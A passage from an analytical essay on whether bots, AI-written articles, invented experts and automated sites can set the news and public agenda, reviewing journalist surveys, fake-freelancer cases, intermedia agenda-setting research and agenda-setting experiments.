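Cision sells software and press-release services to public relations firms, so it has a commercial interest in the ranking's top entry. It also recruited respondents through its own databases. The ranking is still plausible. Muck Rack, which also serves the industry, surveyed 897 journalists in early 2026, most of them in the United States. According to MediaPost's *Journalists Sound Off*, 86 percent said pitches inspired at least some of their stories.

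The share of journalists in Muck Rack's surveys who called social media very important for producing their work fell from 33 percent in 2024 to 23 percent in 2025, according to MediaPost. For the 2026 survey, MediaPost put reliance on social media at 21 percent. These figures are compatible with Cision's 45 percent, because a reporter can often find ideas on social media without considering it very important.

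X is no longer the central social media platform for journalists. Only 37 percent of Cision's respondents named it among the platforms they used most for work, compared with 62 percent for LinkedIn, 54 percent for Instagram and 53 percent for Facebook. Respondents most often used social media to publish or promote their own work (54 percent). Fewer used it to gather information from users for stories (37 percent), pick up trending topics (28 percent), or check or verify information (24 percent).

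More journalists now use AI tools than X, although few seem to use them to find news. Muck Rack found that 82 percent used AI of some kind. In Cision's survey, 48 percent had used it during the past year to brainstorm angles, questions or headlines, and 43 percent for research or fact-checking. Only 10 percent often relied on it for story ideas, which suggests that many choose a subject before asking the software about it. The Reuters Institute found lower figures in the UK in late 2024, when 22 percent of journalists used AI at least monthly for story research and 16 percent for generating ideas. Because the institute counted regular use and Cision counted any use in a year, comparing the two surveys doesn't show how fast the practice grew.

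A chatbot that suggests an angle may influence which aspect of a story stands out, even when the reporter chose the topic. None of these surveys measured whether this happens.

### Invented experts and freelancers

Pitches are the largest source of ideas in Cision's table, and sending one doesn't require followers or a place on a trending list. In several recent cases, invented people got into the news through pitches sent in their names.

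In May 2025 *Wired* published a feature by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard about couples who married in online spaces such as the game *Minecraft*. It quoted several people who don't appear to exist, and *Wired* removed it within days. In August, Tobitt (2025) revealed in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* that other publications had run suspect work under the same name. One was Index on Censorship, a free-expression group, which concluded that a language model had apparently written the article it had published. TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles* counted six publications in all.

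An odd request about payment exposed the writer at *Wired*. Tobitt's *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'* reports that the magazine admitted the article had not received a proper fact-check or a final edit from a senior editor. These checks, part of the magazine's normal procedure, might have caught the article's invented couples.

Experts are easier to invent than whole articles, because a reporter may need only two sentences from them. In January 2026 the trade publication Press Gazette named more than 50 apparently fake experts who had featured over 1,000 times in British newspapers, magazines and websites. *Named* (Waugh, 2026) leaves out real people with exaggerated credentials. The total covers several years and doesn't show that software wrote every comment. NeoMam, a marketing agency that worked with Press Gazette, could not trace a third of the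 experts in a sample of tabloid articles based on public relations material, though some may be real people with little presence online.

Such experts usually comment on subjects that a company wants in the news, so this is agenda-building, and some of it looks plainly commercial. Press Gazette also questioned whether four prolific financial freelancers were real. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they had promoted particular cryptocurrencies in outlets including Forbes and HuffPost. If the accusation is right, someone used invented reporters to promote chosen products to readers under the outlets' names.

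People still seem to organise much of this. Press Gazette reported that an editor at City AM, a London business paper, had traced another fake freelancer, who had used AI, to Nairobi. In the Cision survey, 82 percent of journalists rejected pitches that weren't relevant to their audience, and 79 percent were more likely to consider ones that were. A language model can read a reporter's recent stories and tailor a pitch to them in seconds, so a relevant pitch is now much weaker evidence that a person put effort into it.

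Journalists using AI have also put false quotations into their own stories. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) describes a European journalist who apologised for using AI to fabricate quotes, including some attributed to the article's writer. According to Press Gazette's *AI in journalism*, a quotation that *The New York Times* attributed to a politician turned out in May 2026 to be a summary by an AI tool. In such cases, machine-generated text reaches readers without anyone outside the newsroom trying to plant it.

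These cases show that invented contributors can get published. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because Press Gazette's record also includes fakes that editors caught before publication, and nobody can count the undetected ones. The cases also provide little evidence of an effect on the wider agenda. For example, a feature about weddings in *Minecraft* probably didn't make readers less concerned about issues such as rent.

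### How far checking and the decline of X protect the news

Press Gazette's *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* reports that News UK, Reach and Yahoo News responded to the exposures by removing stories from their archives. Publishers are also reviewing how they use services where reporters post requests for sources. Those services are an obvious target because one person with a language model could answer hundreds of requests a day.

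In 2018, Lukito and colleagues recommended that journalists contact the owner of any tweet they embed, preferably outside Twitter. A telephone or video call would expose many invented patients and experts, but reporters may not have time to make one. In Cision's survey, 50 percent of respondents named accuracy and misinformation among their biggest challenges, and 49 percent named shrinking budgets, staff cuts and heavier workloads.

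Even a careful reporter's checks would usually not stop bots from influencing the agenda. In the hospital example, calling the hospital would expose an invented waiting time, and trying to reach the patient would expose an invented patient, but neither would reveal that software had made a real complaint look common. The reporter would have to examine the accounts behind hundreds of posts, and even researchers with detection software get different answers depending on the cutoff they use to classify an account as a bot. It is easier to report the waiting times, which the hospital can confirm, and leave out any claim about how many people are angry. The article would then be accurate, but the bots would still have got their topic into the news.

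The decline of X probably weakens the old route into the news more than checking does. A trending hashtag there now reaches a smaller share of journalists, and the rest divide their attention among platforms with different feeds. But a story needs only one interested reporter. If hundreds of journalists follow national politics on X, losing half of them would hardly affect a campaign about a national issue, whereas a campaign aimed at a local paper with one health reporter would depend heavily on whether that reporter still used X.

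## How news outlets follow one another, including sites written by machines

After the local paper publishes its story about hospital waiting times, two other outlets can pick up the topic from the paper without seeing any automated posts. This process, called intermedia agenda-setting, could carry a topic that bots started to people who never use the platform where it began. A website written by a language model could also pass topics to other newsrooms if they follow it.

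### Why newsrooms copy one another

An editor has no sure way to tell whether the hospital story belongs on the front page, so a rival's front page is useful evidence. Journalists have little contact with their audiences and take clues about an issue's importance from other media, according to research cited in Vliegenthart and Walgrave's *The Contingency of Intermedia Agenda Setting*. When a second outlet covers a story, that also seems to confirm that the first was right to run it. Outlets also compete for the same audience, and rewriting a rival's story costs less than finding a new one.

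News agencies also make coverage alike. If two papers print the same agency report about the hospital, their agendas will match even if neither editor has read the other paper. A researcher who compares only the two papers could mistake the agency's influence for that of the paper that published first.

Vliegenthart and Walgrave measured how much nine Belgian outlets followed one another between 1993 and 2000. They took 180,265 items from the front pages of five newspapers and the main evening news on four television channels, and sorted them into 25 issues. They tested whether one outlet's attention to an issue helped predict another's, after allowing for the second outlet's own earlier coverage.

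Outlets followed each other quickly. Other outlets' coverage from the day before improved predictions of an outlet's coverage about twice as much as their coverage from two days before. Newspapers influenced television more than television influenced newspapers, but newspapers had little effect on one another. Flemish and French-speaking outlets followed outlets in their own language more, although about two-thirds of the possible influences across the language border were still statistically significant.

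The outlets' same-day coverage was more alike on crime, disasters and other event-driven subjects. They seemed to follow one another slightly less on these subjects, presumably because they were all reacting to the same event, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Vliegenthart and Walgrave also concluded that outlets almost stop following one another in the month before an election, when they all follow the politicians instead. Only 9 of the 72 possible influences between outlets were significant during campaigns, compared with 51 at other times. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the campaign data contained only 1,100 observations, compared with 61,475 in the rest, and the same effect is much harder to detect in a small sample. The average test statistic fell from 4.42 to 0.64, about the drop that the difference in sample size alone would produce.

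The study didn't account for events either, so some of what looks like copying must be outlets reacting to the same news. A large fire that leads the evening news, for example, would probably be on the next morning's front pages even if newspaper editors hadn't watched television.

### Following single stories through a campaign

To get closer to what journalists do, Harder, Sevenans and Van Aelst (2017), in *Intermedia Agenda Setting in the Social Media Age*, followed individual stories through the last weeks of Belgium's 2014 election campaign, because totals for broad issues can mislead. Suppose a news site covers a nurses' strike on Monday and a newspaper covers vaccine prices on Tuesday. Both count as health care, so the newspaper appears to be following the site, although the stories are unrelated. Daily totals also hide which outlet covered a story first, since a news site can pick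 one up within minutes.

The researchers therefore grouped items by the specific event they covered. The most popular story was a leading politician's claim that everyone with a good résumé could find a job in Belgium. The final sample contained 414 stories that appeared on more than one platform, told in 5,260 articles, broadcasts and tweets. The Twitter data centered on 1,317 accounts, including those of 678 journalists and 467 politicians, and excluded tweets that hardly anyone liked or shared.

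They also ran the older kind of analysis, using issue totals for six-hour periods. News sites' attention to an issue predicted later attention from newspapers, television and radio. Tweets by journalists and news organisations predicted coverage in newspapers and on the radio, while politicians' tweets predicted coverage on news sites. Tweets by everyone else, including experts, campaign groups and ordinary citizens, had no detectable effect on any of the news media.

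Other users seem more important when stories are compared one by one. When they and a newspaper covered the same story, they were first 58 percent of the time, typically by almost 13 hours. But a newspaper comes out only once a day, so it is easy to beat. Against news sites, which publish all day, the other users were first on only 42 percent of the stories both covered. Media accounts on Twitter were ahead of the other users on 68 percent of the stories both covered.

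Harder and colleagues say that publishing first doesn't prove influence. They suggest that finding out whether one outlet inspired another might require interviewing the journalists or watching them work.

An anonymous automated account would count as one of the other users, so these results suggest that it would have trouble influencing the news by itself. They are weaker evidence about repost bots, because the study credited each retweet to the person who wrote the original. The study also drew its list of stories from established news media, so it missed any topic that appeared only on Twitter.

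The campaign setting probably reduced outsiders' influence too, since parties and newsrooms plan election coverage in advance. Harder and colleagues expect outsiders to have more room after an unexpected event. A sudden hospital scandal would give bots a better opportunity than a scheduled debate between party leaders.

In *Agenda Trending*, Groshek and Groshek (2013) tested whether topics on Facebook and Twitter predicted those of *The New York Times* and CNN around the 2010 US midterm elections, and found similar limits. They measured the Facebook agenda by the news stories that users shared most, so journalists had already produced much of it.

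### Influence in both directions

Social media appeared more influential in a long Dutch debate over the government's plan to raise the retirement age. In *Intermedia Agenda Setting in a Policy Reform Debate*, van den Heijkant, van Selm and colleagues (2019) compared 5,002 articles in five national newspapers with 77,908 messages from Twitter, Facebook, blogs and forums, published between 2009 and 2016. They identified subissues, such as purchasing power and party politics, and counted how many articles and messages mentioned each one every month.

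An analysis of seven subissues together found influence in both directions between newspapers and social media. One extra newspaper article a month, averaged over three months, was associated with 0.449 extra social media messages in the next month. One extra message was associated with 0.023 extra articles, or about one article for every 43 messages.

Relative to the usual volumes of articles and messages, the two effects were about equal. A 10 percent rise in either went with a rise of roughly 1 percent in the other. The newspapers' effect looks 20 times larger when measured per item, but those two numbers aren't directly comparable. A typical subissue had about five times as many messages as articles, so one extra message was a much smaller proportional change.

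The evidence for social media as an agenda setter was weaker when the researchers tested each subissue separately. Newspaper coverage predicted later social media attention to two subissues, financial risks and purchasing power. Social media attention predicted newspaper coverage of only one, the practical arrangements for pensions, and the total effect was close to zero. Van den Heijkant and colleagues conclude that social media have some agenda-setting power, but traditional news media still have more.

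Monthly counts are a poor way to tell whether newspapers influence social media or the reverse if outlets usually copy one another within a day, as in Belgium. The counts for newspapers and social media also tended to rise and fall in the same month, so the two could have influenced each other quickly or both responded to the same political decisions. The researchers didn't remove newspapers' own posts from the social media data, so part of the apparent influence of social media may have come from newsrooms.

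These studies are fairly typical of the field. Between 1997 and 2019, researchers mostly coded content by hand, concentrated on newspapers and Twitter, and tested which topics moved from one to the other. They usually found that prominent outlets influenced less prominent ones, although recent work found more influence in both directions between old and new media. Harder and colleagues point out that most studies treated a social platform as a single actor. Such studies are a poor guide to bots, because a finding that Twitter led the newspapers could reflect the influence of reporters, politicians or automated accounts.

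### Whether low-credibility sites lead

Sites that publish false stories are a useful comparison for machine-written sites, since both can look like newspapers without having a newspaper's reputation. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, many people feared that false-story sites were setting the agenda for the rest of the media.

Vargo, Guo and Amazeen (2018), in *The agenda-setting power of fake news*, examined online media from 2014 to 2016 and concluded that fake news sites did not have excessive power. The sites had the closest ties to partisan media, and each influenced the other's choice of issues. Partisan outlets seemed especially likely to follow fake news sites in 2016. Newer online outlets also followed them, but less. Fact-checkers had little influence on what the news media covered.

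Vargo's university described the result more strongly in its press release, saying that fake news had "real power over the broader media agenda" because traditional outlets felt increasing pressure to refute false stories (University of Colorado Boulder, 2017). Fake news could gain influence this way, much as liberal outlets gave the Russian agency's tweets space by criticising them. But the published paper's summary reports a close relationship between fake news and partisan outlets, not control over the media as a whole.

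Guo and Vargo (2020), in *"Fake News" and Emerging Online Media Ecosystem*, found that misinformation sites and fact-based media were fairly closely linked in their coverage of Donald Trump, but not of Hillary Clinton. They concluded that fake news sites "added some noise to an already sensationalized news environment".

In a later study, *Intermedia Agenda Setting during the 2016 and 2020 U.S. Presidential Elections*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected headlines about the candidates from the archived home pages of 443 news sites in 2016 and 805 in 2020. They classed a site as low-credibility if any of five published lists marked it as fake or unreliable. For each topic, such as health care or a candidate's scandals, they tested whether one group's attention to it predicted the other group's over the next few days.

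Low-credibility sites never persistently led on any of the ten main topics, for any candidate in either year. High-credibility sites led on an average of 5.5 topics about Trump and three about his opponents. Their advantage shrank between the two elections. They led on four topics about Clinton in 2016 but only two about Joe Biden in 2020, when the two groups also influenced each other more often.

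Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with the finding that partisan outlets followed fake news sites in 2016, because their comparison divided sites by credibility and partisan outlets could be in either group. When they divided the sites by ideology instead, right-leaning outlets persistently led on a few topics about Trump in 2020, including civil rights. A false story may therefore travel from an obscure site to a partisan one even if low-credibility sites don't appear to lead overall.

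Because the method looks for a pattern across hundreds of sites over 90 days, it can also miss one story that spreads widely. If one invented story reached every major newspaper and the next hundred reached none, the analysis would probably find no leader. Chen and colleagues add that their tests show correlations and aren't enough to establish cause.

Low-credibility sites stayed on some subjects longer than high-credibility sites did. After Clinton fainted in September 2016, they kept discussing controversies about her for much longer. They may be better at keeping their own readers interested in a topic than at getting other newsrooms to cover it.

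### How much of the web machines write

None of these election studies separated human from machine writing. In 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, a Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Later measurements are much lower, and they vary mainly because researchers count different things.

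Three studies relied on software that detects AI writing. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers newly published articles, and Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) covers webpages of all kinds. Both used Common Crawl, a large public archive of webpages. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles collected from the websites of 1,528 newspapers.

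| Source | What it counted | Share with signs of AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English-language articles and listicles, early 2026 | 49.9% |
| Pew Research Center | Webpages dated after ChatGPT's launch, July 2026 | 35% |
| Pew Research Center | All sampled webpages, July 2026 | about 10% |
| Russell and colleagues | Articles on US newspaper websites, summer 2025 | 9.1% |

Pew's two figures differ because most of the web is older than the models, as The Next Web (2026) points out. Graphite's figure, which has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025, is higher partly because it leaves out other kinds of pages and counts only articles that are mostly AI-written. Many of those articles are marketing, so the figure doesn't mean that AI writes half the news.

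Graphite is a marketing agency that helps companies get found through search engines and chatbots, so it has a commercial interest in how AI articles perform. Its method is fairly careful. Graphite averaged the results of three detectors and tested them on articles published before ChatGPT. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of those articles as AI-written.

Pew, a nonprofit research organisation, does not sell AI detection, but it used a detector made by Pangram, a company that does. Pangram employees also co-wrote the newspaper study with university researchers. The company benefits if people believe that AI writing is common and hard to spot. However, a competing detector agreed with Pangram's labels on 88 percent of the 1,000 news articles checked.

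The newspaper study is the most relevant to agenda-setting, and it found AI writing mainly in less influential papers. The detector flagged 1.7 percent of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3 percent at smaller ones. It flagged weather articles most often, at 27.7 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for crime and justice and 4.3 percent for conflict and war. Voters in Chapel Hill put foreign policy and law and order at the top of their list in 1968, and reporters still seem to write most of the coverage of such subjects themselves.

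An AI-written article is also poor evidence that AI chose the subject. An editor may have assigned the story and a reporter may have gathered the facts before using a model to write it up. Russell and colleagues found that 3.98 percent of all articles mixed human and AI text, but they couldn't tell what the AI had contributed. Readers usually can't tell either, since only seven of the 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand disclosed the use of AI.

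AI may nevertheless make it easier for outlets to copy one another. The detector flagged 31 percent of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, and Russell and colleagues think bilingual local outlets may be relying on automated translation. An editor in 1990s Belgium who wanted a story from across the language border needed someone to translate it. A model can now do that in seconds, which probably weakens one of the barriers Vliegenthart and Walgrave found.

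Copying could spread mistakes as well as topics. Russell and colleagues report that 41 percent of the articles labelled as AI-generated contained invented claims. An error in an established local paper is more likely to reach other newsrooms than the same error on an unknown website, because editors already treat the paper as a source.

### Automated sites and the Pravda network

Some sites publish AI-written articles with little or no human editing. The number of these sites is hard to interpret because one operator can add a hundred by registering more web addresses. Researchers also have to judge from the outside whether anyone checks the articles. A large count shows that such sites are cheap to run, but other journalists may not read them.

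The Pravda network, a group of websites that automatically republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, is the best-known attempt to use a large volume of articles for political purposes. A link from an established site is better evidence of the network's influence than the number of articles it publishes, because a link shows at least that someone has found its pages.

Links to the Pravda network need to be sorted by purpose as well as counted. One newspaper may link to a Pravda page to debunk it, while another cites the page as an ordinary source. Both give the subject some attention, but only the second treats the network as a guide to the news. Even then, the story may not have started with the network, which takes much of its material from Russian state media and Telegram channels. A newspaper that finds a story on a Pravda site may be indirectly following those sources. The network's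 material could also reach readers without going through a newsroom, in AI answers that cite it.

### What would show that a machine-written site led others

A newsroom can't copy a story that nobody there has seen. Graphite reports that AI-generated articles mostly don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. It also suspects, but didn't measure, that they attract less traffic than human-written ones. A thousand automated articles about a hospital could easily have less influence than one in the newspaper that local editors read every morning.

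Even if a machine-written site published a story first, that wouldn't show that other outlets had followed it. Automated sites can publish within seconds of a press release, a police report or an agency story, so they will often be ahead of newspapers using the same source. Similarly, the Twitter users' 13-hour lead over Belgian newspapers owed a lot to printing schedules.

Distinctive mistakes are stronger evidence of copying. Suppose an automated site reports that patients at the hospital wait 11 hours on average, when the true figure is seven. If two newspapers then print the wrong figure, and no agency or press release contains it, they probably got it from the site, directly or indirectly. A correct figure would be much weaker evidence, because the hospital could have given it to all of them. A link to the site or a reporter's account of finding the story there would be stronger evidence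 than a shared mistake.

This would show where the newspapers got the story, but they might have covered waiting times that week anyway. To test that, researchers could collect 40 true but minor local stories, choose 20 at random for an automated site to publish, and count how many from each half appeared in other outlets over the next week. If newspapers covered 12 of the published stories and only three of the others, the site would very probably have influenced their agenda. If they covered about the same number from each half, the site would have added text to the web without noticeably changing the news.

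## How coverage changes what the public thinks is important

After three newspapers cover the hospital's waiting times, the topic becomes a public concern only if readers start to rank it above their other worries. McCombs and Valenzuela count more than 400 studies that have repeated the Chapel Hill test, and most, like the original, leave it unclear whether the coverage caused the concern. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide what goes into the news that participants see.

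### Television news with added stories

In November 1980 and February 1981, Iyengar and colleagues paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch the evening news at Yale University on four consecutive days. The researchers had replaced stories in the middle of the programme with older network reports about one national problem, but the viewers thought they were seeing the previous night's network broadcast.

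The viewers filled in a questionnaire the day before the first broadcast and another the day after the last. For each of eight problems, they rated how important it was, whether the government should do more about it, how much they cared and how much they talked about it. The four answers gave each problem a score from 4 to 20.

In the first experiment, 13 people saw stories about weaknesses in American defence and 15 saw none. The second had 44 people in three groups. Each group saw stories about either defence, pollution or inflation, and none about the other two.

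| Experiment and problem | Stories added | Total length | Result among viewers who saw them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: defence | 4 | 18 minutes | Rose from sixth to second of eight |
| Second: defence | 5 | 17 minutes | Rose from sixth to fourth |
| Second: pollution | 5 | 15 minutes | Rose from fifth to second |
| Second: inflation | 8 | 21 minutes | No detectable rise in importance |

Inflation got the most airtime and was the only problem that didn't become more important to viewers. They had given it an average score of 18.5 out of 20 before the experiment, so it had little room to rise.

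The changes in rank look more dramatic than the changes in score. Viewers of the defence and pollution stories scored those problems roughly one to two points higher than other viewers did, after adjusting for their first answers. Scores in the middle of a list are often close together, so a point or two can move a problem up several places.

The experiments were also small. Iyengar and colleagues assigned people to groups by whole viewing sessions of five to ten, so one talkative viewer could have influenced several others. In the first experiment, because some people dropped out, the defence and comparison groups ended up watching at different times of day. The second experiment didn't have that flaw and again found an effect for defence, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The effects lasted at least 24 hours, but the researchers didn't test beyond that.

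Viewers who remembered more of the added stories didn't become more concerned than those who remembered less. But the more viewers argued with the stories in their heads, measured by the objections they listed, the less their concern rose (a correlation of −0.40). One viewer, for example, called a report on toxic waste overdone because the reporter had no evidence linking the waste to lung disease. People who knew more about politics raised more objections.

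### Hearing that a topic is in the news

If remembering the details doesn't matter, perhaps people only need to notice that a topic is getting a lot of attention. *Agenda Cueing Effects of News and Social Media* (Stoycheff, Pingree and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two experiments. An agenda cue gives people the impression that a problem has had heavy coverage, whether or not they have seen any of it.

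Cues about the news raised the perceived importance of five of the six issues tested, and cues about Twitter users raised that of four. The news cues had larger effects on average, about 78 percent as large as those in classic agenda-setting experiments. For gun control, the effects of both kinds of cue matched the largest effects in those experiments.

The Twitter result matters for bots because a trending list is a cue of this kind. The cue experiments suggest that some of the silent users whom Schlessinger and colleagues couldn't count may have come to see a trending topic as more important. But a real trending hashtag is probably a weaker cue than those in the experiments, because users can scroll past it and may not be able to tell from a phrase alone which problem it concerns.

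### Three extra articles and 13,166 posts

The viewers at Yale had no other programme to watch. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, tested what coverage does when people are free to ignore it. They persuaded news outlets to let them decide when certain stories would run, which took nearly five years to arrange. In all, 48 mostly small outlets took part, some only in trial runs. The 33 in the main experiments included *The Nation*, *Ms. Magazine* and Truthout.

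For each experiment, the researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or abortion. Between two and five outlets volunteered and agreed on a specific subject, and each prepared an article that would still be worth reading a few weeks later. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected no big news on the subject and flipped a coin to select one. The outlets published their articles that week, usually on a Tuesday, and promoted them as they normally would. In the other week, the outlets tried not to publish more than usual on the subject.

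The researchers ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. Because a coin flip determined which weeks the articles appeared in, events can't explain why people talked more about a policy area in those weeks.

Each experiment added about three articles, raising the outlets' output in the policy area from 7.7 to 10.7. Twitter posts about the whole policy area rose by 19.4 percent on the first day, and the effect faded to roughly zero by the sixth. Over the six days, Twitter users wrote 13,166 additional posts, which equals 62.7 percent of the average volume for one day, or 10.4 percent of the volume for six.

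Only about 570 of the extra posts were about the specific subject of the articles. An article about a protest over an immigration law, for example, might mostly get people talking about immigration in general. The articles also drew in new people, with 3,287 more accounts than usual posting about the policy area on the first day.

This is a large effect for three articles in small outlets, but the estimate is very uncertain. King and colleagues kept adding experiments until the result became statistically significant. They say a rough confidence interval would run from zero to about 26,000 extra posts, about twice the estimate, with values near the middle more likely.

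The effect also varied widely between experiments. First-day discussion rose by only about 5 percent in the median experiment, fell by 16 percent or more in a quarter of them, and rose about tenfold in one. Omitting any single outlet barely changed the average, so one popular publication doesn't explain the result. An editor who publishes three articles can usually expect a modest response, and occasionally a huge one.

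The researchers checked 200 posts by hand and attributed 28 to bots. The rate was similar in weeks with and without the articles, so bots don't seem to explain the increase. If their share stayed the same, though, they wrote about a seventh of the extra posts.

King and colleagues measured what people said in public, which can differ from what they privately consider important. Zhang (2021) treats survey answers and social media posts as two versions of the public agenda. Someone may post about abortion but tell a pollster that prices are the country's biggest problem, and a voter who worries about rent may never post. The experiment is strong evidence that coverage can start a public conversation, but it doesn't show whether anyone changed their ranking of problems.

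### True and false stories on a German news site

King has since tested how a large outlet's stories affect individual readers. For *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a news site that reaches about 45 percent of adult internet users in Germany. Visitors who agreed to take part in the experiment saw a copy of the site's homepage that the researchers controlled, which contained either a true story or a false one. One true story reported that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and the false version reported that crime had risen.

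The story appeared either as ordinary news or as sponsored content from TruthExpress.de, a site the researchers had invented. As soon as a visitor scrolled or clicked, the page closed and three questions appeared, covering a fact, an attitude and a policy. The researchers repeated the experiment with stories about unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap. In total, more than 15,000 people took part.

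Among people who read the true story about crime in the news column, 68.5 percent correctly answered that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 percent of those who read the false version, a difference of 33.3 percentage points. For the invented sponsor, the difference was 23.7 points. The other three topics also showed large effects on knowledge, with a somewhat smaller effect for the sponsor.

Attitudes and policy preferences hardly changed. Readers who had just learned that crime was rising felt about as safe walking alone after dark as those who had learned it was falling. This limits what can be concluded from the earlier experiment, in which the balance of opinion on Twitter moved 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles took. King and colleagues cautioned that this shift didn't necessarily mean anyone had changed their mind. Perhaps the articles mainly prompted people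 who already agreed with them to speak up.

The German experiment didn't measure whether the stories made crime seem more important. Its design would also have hidden much of any such effect, because every participant in the crime experiment saw a story about crime, true or false, and both versions could have raised concern about crime equally. Detecting that would take a comparison group that saw nothing about crime. The lack of change in attitudes is therefore evidence against quick persuasion, but provides little evidence about agenda-setting.

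The exposure was also very short. Anand and colleagues showed each person one story on one page and asked their questions immediately afterward, whereas the viewers at Yale saw 15 to 21 minutes of added coverage over several days. A month of crime stories might well change how safe people feel.

### The average effect and what changes it

*A Meta-Analysis of News Media's Public Agenda-Setting Effects, 1972–2015* (Luo, Burley and colleagues, 2019) combined 67 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.49 between media and public agendas, close to the 0.53 found in the earlier meta-analysis. Squaring 0.49 gives 0.24, so differences in coverage are associated with roughly a quarter of the variation in public concern. The individual studies leave it uncertain whether coverage causes that concern, and averaging them doesn't resolve this.

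Direct experience of an issue usually weakens the effect of coverage. Harold Zucker, a media researcher, argued in 1978 that people rely on the news for problems they don't meet in daily life. He found that coverage clearly influenced public concern about pollution, drug abuse and energy, but had little influence on concern about the cost of living, unemployment and crime. This may be another reason the inflation stories failed at Yale, since the viewers saw prices rising whenever they went shopping. A story about hospital waits should have the most effect on readers who haven't been to the hospital lately.

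People also differ in how much guidance they want. McCombs and David Weaver called this the need for orientation. It is highest when a subject seems relevant to people and they feel uncertain about it. A pregnant woman who has just moved to the city cares about the hospital but doesn't know whether it is any good, so a front-page story may influence her strongly. A nurse who works there cares just as much, but the story may influence her less because she already knows how long patients wait.

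The strength of agenda-setting also varies between countries. The University of Kansas's *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country* (2018) describes a comparison of 16 nations on five continents, which linked the strength of the effect to people's age, education and political ideology, and to their country's economic development and media freedom. Results from American voters in 1968 or 1980 may therefore be a poor guide to how the same coverage affects people elsewhere.

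Coverage has less effect on the public as a whole when the audience is divided, even if it still influences those who see it. Suppose a week of stories in the local paper adds 10 percentage points to the share of readers who name the hospital as the city's main problem. The citywide figure rises by 10 points if everyone reads the paper, but by only three if three in ten do, unless those readers talk to their neighbours. When people follow different outlets and feeds, it takes more coverage in more places to change the citywide figure by the same amount.

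King and colleagues found that their articles raised discussion by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and people in different regions. However, they couldn't identify a party for most Twitter users, and the people most likely to ignore national politics may not have been on Twitter. The data also end in early 2016, so they don't show how divided the audience is now.

### Crowding out and distraction

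An issue can also lose public attention because another one has gained it. Jian-Hua Zhu called agenda-setting a zero-sum game in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), because people have limited time and can worry about only so many things at once. He examined how the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf War and the recession competed for Americans' attention in 1990 and 1991, and found that when one gained public attention, it tended to do so at the expense of the others.

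Some of this comes from how pollsters ask the question. If each person can name only one most important problem, the shares must add up to 100 percent. When the hospital's share rises from 10 to 25 percent, the other problems lose a combined 15 points, even if nobody has become less worried about rent. Politicians read the poll, so the loss still has consequences.

The Yale questionnaire let people give all eight problems a high score, so it is a rough test of whether people's total concern is limited. In the first experiment, viewers who saw the defence stories ended up less concerned than the comparison group about five of the other seven problems, after adjusting for their first answers. Crowding out would produce this pattern, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and with 28 people the pattern could easily be chance.

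There is better evidence that stories displace one another in the news itself. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), studied about 5,000 natural disasters worldwide between 1968 and 2002. They compared disasters that happened when American television news was busy with those that happened when it was quiet. The Olympic Games, for example, take up airtime but do not affect how badly an earthquake's survivors need help.

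Eisensee and Strömberg found that disasters got less coverage when there was a lot of other news, and that the US government was then less likely to send relief. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving aid. The Games displaced news of disasters without anyone intending it. The study did not measure how much the public cared about each disaster.

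Governments can also crowd out a topic on purpose. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts examined such an effort in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017). Leaked emails from a local propaganda office contained more than 43,000 posts written to look like the opinions of ordinary citizens. The researchers estimated from these that the government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year nationwide.

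The leaked posts hardly ever argued with the government's critics, although many observers had assumed that such writers did. Most praised the country, its revolutionary history or the Communist Party, and they came in bursts, often when officials had reason to fear protests. King, Pan and Roberts concluded that the aim was to change the subject, since arguing would have kept people's attention on the complaint.

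The people who wrote these posts were mostly government employees who did it alongside their regular jobs, so the study is not evidence about bots, although a language model could now produce similar praise at much lower cost. The researchers could see when the posts appeared and what they were about, but they didn't measure whether readers stopped thinking about the original complaint. The study is therefore better evidence of what the government was trying to do than of whether it worked.

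### Which effects need a trusted source

One explanation of agenda-setting is that readers treat a front-page story as a sign that a competent editor considered the topic important. If so, the effect should depend on whether readers trust the editor. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick found a similar pattern for priming in *News Media Impact on the Ingredients of Presidential Evaluations* (2000). Coverage had the most effect on how people judged the president among those who trusted the media and knew a lot about politics.

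This is hard to reconcile with the Yale results, in which the most knowledgeable viewers were the best at resisting the coverage's influence. Knowledge may help people either argue with a story or work out what its prominence implies, depending on whether they trust the source. Stoycheff and colleagues tested more directly whether trust in the media's choice of stories made agenda cues stronger, and got inconsistent results.

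The evidence is too mixed to say how much influence a news source loses when readers don't trust it. An unknown automated site would probably lose some, because its readers have no reason to think that anyone with good judgement chose its lead story. The viewers at Yale thought they were watching ABC or NBC, so the results may not apply to such a site.

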